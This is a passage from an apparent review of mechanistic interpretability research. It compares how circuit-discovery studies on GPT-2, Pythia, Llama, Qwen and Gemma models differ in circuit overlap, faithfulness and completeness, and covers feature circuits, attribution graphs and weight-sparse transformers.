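Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% in the models above 70M, but those circuits were also much more accurate. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree in 79% of cases (0.88² + 0.12²). At 96% accuracy, they agree in 92%. The reported agreement is therefore about what unrelated errors would produce, so κ might be close to zero there too.

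The two findings are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues call circuits interchangeable when they have nearly the same accuracy, and Mahale calls them uncorrelated when they fail on different examples, so two circuits with 95% accuracy can be both interchangeable and uncorrelated. A low κ rules out identical behaviour, but circuits with the same main mechanism could still make different mistakes if they had lost different supporting edges.

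The studies also varied different things:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | copying | indirect objects |
| What varied | word frequency and the sample of prompts | search objective, ablation, corrupted input, score, threshold, prompt variant and sample |
| What stayed fixed | search method, ablation and each model's threshold | model and general task |
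| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% above 70M | 51–95%, depending on size |

The ablation and the score determine what a circuit has to supply, as in the compiled program X-Proportion, so changing them arguably changes the task. The combination of ablation and corrupted input accounted for 79% of the variance in the log size of Mahale's circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that results depended on the ablation. When they retested their own circuits with zero ablation, those from the three largest models fell to near chance.

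Some of Mahale's circuits are therefore answers to different questions, and their disagreement doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms for one task. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who presents a single circuit as "the general logic" of a system, because the reader needs to know which question the analyst asked. Fixing one choice doesn't solve the problem. The choice of score had the most influence on the statement, yet 59.4% of pairs still differed when Mahale compared only circuits chosen with the same score.

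Neither study made a fairer comparison, which would test only Mahale's accurate circuits, all under the same ablation and on the same prompts.

### Looking for circuits that don't overlap

The circuits in both studies differed as a by-product of changes in the prompts or settings. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits deliberately. They trained a mask over GPT-2 small's edges, and then trained another with a penalty for choosing the same edges:

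loss = faithfulness loss + size penalty + completeness loss + overlap penalty

Two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. With everything else in the model set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every sentence. Removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%.

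They also ran the search 20 times. Without the overlap penalty, all the circuits shared 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of them. With the penalty, they shared 11 of 7,382. Those 11 edges alone were still enough to get the right name in more than 90% of sentences, so the circuits have more in common than one would expect from the edge counts.

The smallest circuit found has three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. The zero ablation probably explains the circuit's success. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more than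 that of "Mary", the right answer. A circuit can therefore pass an accuracy test using a method that the model doesn't normally use.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. When they banned all three, they no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good circuits when they searched separately on sentences where the right name comes first and sentences where it comes second. But each half is easier than the whole task, because a circuit can succeed on one half by always choosing the first name, or on the other by always choosing the second, without detecting which name occurs twice.

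They conclude that several mechanisms for a task are active at the same time in normal operation. Their results support the narrower claim that GPT-2 small contains many small subgraphs that are each enough to perform the task under zero ablation. The circuits also varied less under a stricter score. With another mask-training method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to rank the right name higher, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

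### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Different circuits can also be correct for different prompts. Most search methods average each edge's importance over a dataset, which assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when that assumption is false.

They mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in each box and the model has to say what one of the boxes holds. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with 5% of the edges:

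| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appear in both of the single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

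A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, subject matter or complexity, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. Any loss beyond sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures were small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth object.

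Structural overlap hardly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred only one way, and 45% for pairs that didn't transfer either way.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching. They score every edge on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, different circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had also given the method the number of variants, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

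Prompts in the indirect-object dataset may not all use the same circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits traced for single prompts fall into groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depend strongly on which name comes first, while in a Pythia model they depend more on the wording. GPT-2 small's name mover head 9.9 receives different signals in the two name orders, so two circuits can share a head without performing the same computation.

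### Noise and the choice of method

A search can return different circuits even when the prompts and settings are equivalent. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled that order, the circuits ACDC found averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. Some edges may be interchangeable, like the inputs to an OR gate, so that the order of testing determines which ones the search keeps.

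Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability to the scores of single edges. They measured the exact effect of corrupting each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The variation in the exact effects can't be due to the gradient approximation. The model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, or the same mechanism to different degrees.

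They then ran the refined method EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. Circuits from the resampled datasets overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. Fresh samples would normally vary about as much as resampled ones, so the gap between 56% and 79% may partly reflect how the datasets were built.

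Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the method returned indirect-object circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one edge, an overlap of 7%. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so neither was a good account of its behaviour. The overlap was similarly low on the end-date task, at 9%, where the circuits matched the model's answer about 80% of the time.

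Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 80%. The averages for the copying circuits are all below 80%, even though the circuits transfer well, so the rule measures whether the same edges recur under resampling rather than whether the circuit works.

High overlap can be uninformative too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. Many of the shared components were MLP layers, and ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. EAP-IG's circuits were repeatable partly because they contained components necessary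 for many tasks.

Researchers can easily report how much a circuit depends on pruning thresholds. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeps the edges that survive every time, much as *Certified Circuits* does with subsamples of the examples. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs pruned with nine such combinations had an average overlap of 33%. The surviving edges depend less on one arbitrary cutoff, but they still depend on the method that built the graph.

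### Telling the sources apart

Two circuits for one behaviour may therefore differ because of noise in the search, mixed inputs, the analyst's choices, or redundancy in the model. Each calls for a different test:

| Source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the search | Repeat the search with the same settings on new samples, or test the edges in another order | The edges change, but the circuits still transfer |
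| Mixed inputs | Find a circuit for each group of prompts and run it on the other groups | Circuits fail outside their own group |
| Analyst's choices | Keep the prompts fixed, change one setting, and run all the circuits under one common test | Circuits differ much more than in repeated runs |
| Redundancy in the model | In the intact model, remove the edges found only in circuit A, then only those in B, then both sets | Either removal does little harm, but both together break the behaviour |

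Repeated runs have to come first, because they show how much circuits differ when nothing relevant has changed. In the 1.4B model, circuits from repeated runs within a band overlap by 38.5%, so the 36.6% overlap between bands is not strong evidence of specialisation. Transfer tests can then distinguish the effects of mixed inputs from noise, provided that the circuits are accurate on their own prompts and comparable in size.

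Redundancy has the least direct evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results could mean that the model has several independent routes or that the search picks arbitrarily among equivalent subgraphs. They say only targeted ablation of several circuits could decide between the two. Breaking the task by removing a whole circuit doesn't rule out a second route in the full model, because a circuit can contain one complete route and a vital piece of another, like {a₁, a₂, b₁} in the two-chain model. The completeness loss of Chen, Jin and colleagues favours such circuits because it is lower when removing the circuit breaks the task.

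Their result closest to the test in the table concerns the three-edge circuit. Removing any one of its edges from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, so removing one should already stop anything from passing along it. The result looks like redundancy, but some of the edges must also matter to other routes, which the experiment doesn't identify.

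## Circuits made of features, and circuits in newer models

Some researchers build circuits from learned features instead of attention heads, neurons or the edges between them. The usual criteria still apply, but features only approximate the model's activations, so the graph needs extra nodes for what they miss.

### Feature circuits and error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They added an error term to each autoencoder's sum of features to hold the part of the activation that the features don't capture. The sum therefore equals the original activation exactly, and the model's output doesn't change. Each node of the graph is either one feature or one error term, at one token position.

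Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and mean-ablated the rest. They measured faithfulness with the rescaled score, which is 1 for the whole model and 0 when every node is ablated. They tested completeness with the removal test on the same scale, so the ideal score is 0.

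Marks and colleagues built feature circuits in which fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Their neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Knocking out a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of sizes favours feature circuits, because an error node counts as one node but is a vector of 512 numbers. The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, yet removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. If an autoencoder had learned nothing, the error term would contain the whole activation, and a circuit made of such error nodes could be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. A faithfulness score for a feature circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how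 much the score depends on error nodes. Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers intact when they measured faithfulness, because features there mostly detect particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

Their "neurons" were single coordinates of the same activation vectors, including the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later used the activations inside MLP layers and found circuits about as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Some of the advantage that features had in 2024 may therefore have come from the choice of neurons.

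A feature circuit can be useful even if it is far from complete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one, and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, many of which concerned gender. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Accuracy for the group it classified worst, such as female professors, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. They could do this because the features were interpretable. They abandoned an attempt to do the same with neurons because almost none were.

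### Circuits small enough to read

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses feature circuits to study sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles their structure. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". In "After the politician signed the bill", a comma after "bill" would make the bill the thing signed, while "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. The score is the difference between the logits of the two continuations.

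They kept only features with a large effect on the choice and interpreted every one by hand. The resulting circuits were small, but their faithfulness was poor:

| Model | Sentences like | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | The guitarist knew the song | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | After the politician signed the bill | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The guitarist knew the song | 179 | 0.07 |
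| Gemma-2-2B | After the politician signed the bill | 182 | 0.23 |

A score of 0.07 means the circuit recovers 7% of the model's preference, measured from the fully ablated baseline. A score of 3.48 is no better, because the circuit's preference is then about three and a half times as strong as the model's. Hanna and Mueller think this circuit lacks many features that favour the other continuation. The score may also be high because they divided before averaging, which can inflate it, whereas Marks and colleagues averaged first.

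Getting a faithfulness score close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. That was too many to interpret by hand, and automatic labelling tended to overlook grammatical roles. Adding features also didn't move the score steadily towards 1, so a slightly larger circuit could be less faithful than a smaller one.

Still, the features they identified did affect the model's choice. In sentences like the one about the politician, Hanna and Mueller strengthened the features that detect subjects, turned off those that detect objects, and adjusted those that mark the end of a clause. This reversed Pythia-70M's preference, while changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The result held on a benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. An unfaithful circuit can therefore contain real causes of the behaviour, even though it is not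 the whole mechanism.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace the computation behind individual answers in much larger models. They first built a replacement model, in which learned features take the place of the MLP layers. These features predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it is given. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

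For a given prompt, they then fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and add error nodes so that every activation matches the original model's. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and a single number describes how much one node directly affects another. An attribution graph shows these numbers as weights on edges that run from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the output logits.

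The output matches the model's by construction, because the error nodes make up any difference. An ordinary faithfulness score would therefore be uninformative, and two other scores measure how much the graph depends on errors:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The rest traces back to error nodes.
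- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from an error node. B gets 70% of its input from feature A and 30% from another error node, and A gets all of its input from the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1, B has 0.8 and A has 0.56, so the score is

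(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 1) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 81%

The completeness score is higher because it counts the steps in a path that features explain, even if an error enters elsewhere in that path.

This "completeness" differs from both Wang and colleagues' criterion and the removal test. It describes how much of one run the features account for, and involves no knockouts. A graph of the Mary and John sentence could score 100% and still not show how GPT-2 small's backup heads respond when the name movers are knocked out. To check that the model depends on a feature, researchers have to alter the feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

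The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes this point and adds that the connections between features are noisy when averaged over many prompts, so the method needs a separate graph for each prompt to give clean results. The paper also warns that these circuits may partly reflect which features researchers chose to learn.

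### Training a model to have small circuits

The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* avoids the approximation by changing the model itself. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training is less able to spread a concept over many neurons. An edge in these circuits is a single weight between two individual neurons or channels, and interpreting it requires no second network.

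They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string that opened with a double quote should close with a single or a double one. For each task they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached an average loss of 0.15 with everything outside it mean-ablated. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The circuits did well on the faithfulness test and also on the removal test, in which knocking out a circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

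The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit.

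Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close it with too few brackets. The complete model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the proposed algorithm than a faithfulness score alone, because a subgraph can score well without helping researchers predict what will make the model fail.

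The small sizes need some qualification, because the researchers removed some nodes by hand after the automatic pruning and simplified the bracket circuit by merging apparently redundant parts. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned circuits' final logits, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general. A target loss measures how well a circuit does the task, which isn't quite the same as how closely it matches the model.

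When the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves prediction and shrinks the circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

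Researchers have tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with maps that translate activations in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, suggest that the two models represent some of the same variables.

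### Seventy-nine heads or 189

Gao and Gao applied Wang and colleagues' criteria to ordinary dense models in their study of prompts that label sentences with invented words. In their account of Qwen3-4B, some heads store the class of each example sentence at its label. Other heads, called readers, compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. A third group, which they call brakes, suppresses the most recent label. Knocking out 24 brakes made the model favour that label and raised the score by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

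To test faithfulness, they kept only the named heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position, where the model gives its answer. All earlier positions ran normally. The test therefore shows whether the named heads can read the stored examples, but not whether they can store them. These are the scores when the replacement values came from another prompt with the same pair of labels:

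| Heads kept at the final position | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the score. In this table, the heads keep 49% for one pair of labels and 59% for the other. With mean ablation, they keep 60% and 77%.

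The larger set came from prompts whose labels had meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao knocked out heads one at a time on these prompts and added 110 that mattered, including both readers and brakes. The resulting circuit scores more than twice as high as the whole model on the invented labels. Much of this is because the upper-layer heads it still leaves out push the model away from the right answer on balance, so removing them raises the score. Leaving out the negative name movers raised the score of the naive circuit for indirect objects in the same way.

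Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining upper-layer heads no longer lowers the score. Wang and colleagues test completeness differently, and by their definition of faithfulness the larger circuit is worse than the 79-head circuit. It does the task better but matches the model less closely. For "foo" and "bar", its score differs from the model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads. For "zorp" and "quil", the differences are 1.26 and 0.47.

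The replacement values matter as much as the choice of heads. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, an earlier set of 67 named heads did no better than random heads or no heads. These averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on the task that the late layers received inputs unlike any they normally process.

Gao and Gao also found a mistake in their first version of the resampling test. The test took each replacement from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with the other pair of invented labels, so the replaced heads could still supply the right mapping between sentences and label positions. With this error, the 79 heads scored 0.49 above the whole model on "foo" and "bar". After the correction, the heads scored 0.28 below it.

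Gao and Gao gave up on finding a minimal set because no head in the intact model was individually necessary. No head contributed more than 0.2 directly to the answer, so a score of 1.3 would require at least seven heads, and the model uses many more. They instead describe a population of heads by the directions in the residual stream that it reads or writes, and check that these directions matter more than random ones. They acknowledge that they didn't run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which could show that a head is necessary once others have been removed.

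The limit on each head's output explains why one head isn't enough, but not why the model uses so many. Gao and Gao knocked out 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the score by 0.89 on "zorp" and "quil". Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The 17 heads must have carried information that the other three lacked. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work across so many heads.

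### Complete accounts and small circuits

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team was having more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. These tools were becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, although the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

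Gao and Gao illustrate part of the difficulty. They needed 189 heads to account for a choice between two labels, and those heads cover only how the model processes the examples at the end of the prompt. But explaining a whole model is a much larger goal than finding a circuit for one behaviour, so difficulty in explaining the model doesn't rule out finding such a circuit.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide some of the best evidence that small circuits exist in ordinary models. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. The relevant signal uses only one of the head's 256 dimensions.

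They measured the circuit's necessity by mean-ablating it, and its sufficiency by copying its activations from a sentence whose subject has the other number, such as "The keys to the cabinet" in place of "The key to the cabinet". The score is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. It is normally 3.48, and becomes −3.48 if the whole sentence is swapped. Ablating the circuit reduced it to 0.76, and swapping the circuit's activations changed it to −2.29:

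necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Ablating the same head and all the MLP layers that Yao and colleagues considered gave a necessity of only 83%, although those layers contain about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. It failed when an adverb came before the verb.

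The 83% isn't comparable to the 60% for Gao and Gao's heads, because Gao and Gao used a harder test. They replaced the other heads' outputs, whereas when activations are copied into the circuit, the rest of the model can still help produce the new answer. Yao and colleagues also chose some neurons by hand and left out the first MLP layer, a second head that carries some of the signal, and neurons at the preposition. They say their circuit isn't the complete mechanism.

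They also found that a circuit can change while the behaviour stays almost the same. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000 in training, when it got 99% of the sentence pairs right. Two heads in the last layer then carried the signal. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. The neurons switched to the new head too, and fewer of them were needed to control the verb. In ten versions of a smaller Pythia model, the three most important heads were never the same at step 2,000 as at the end.

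Small circuits may be easier to find for agreement because the model has to pass on only one fact, whether the subject is singular or plural. Gao and Gao also found that some steps in their task were concentrated, with two heads carrying 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, even though about ninety heads read the labels. Model size also matters. A tiny transformer they trained from scratch on a similar task used only one or two readers. In the Qwen3 family, the largest effect of any single reader fell from 22% of the model's score at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion.
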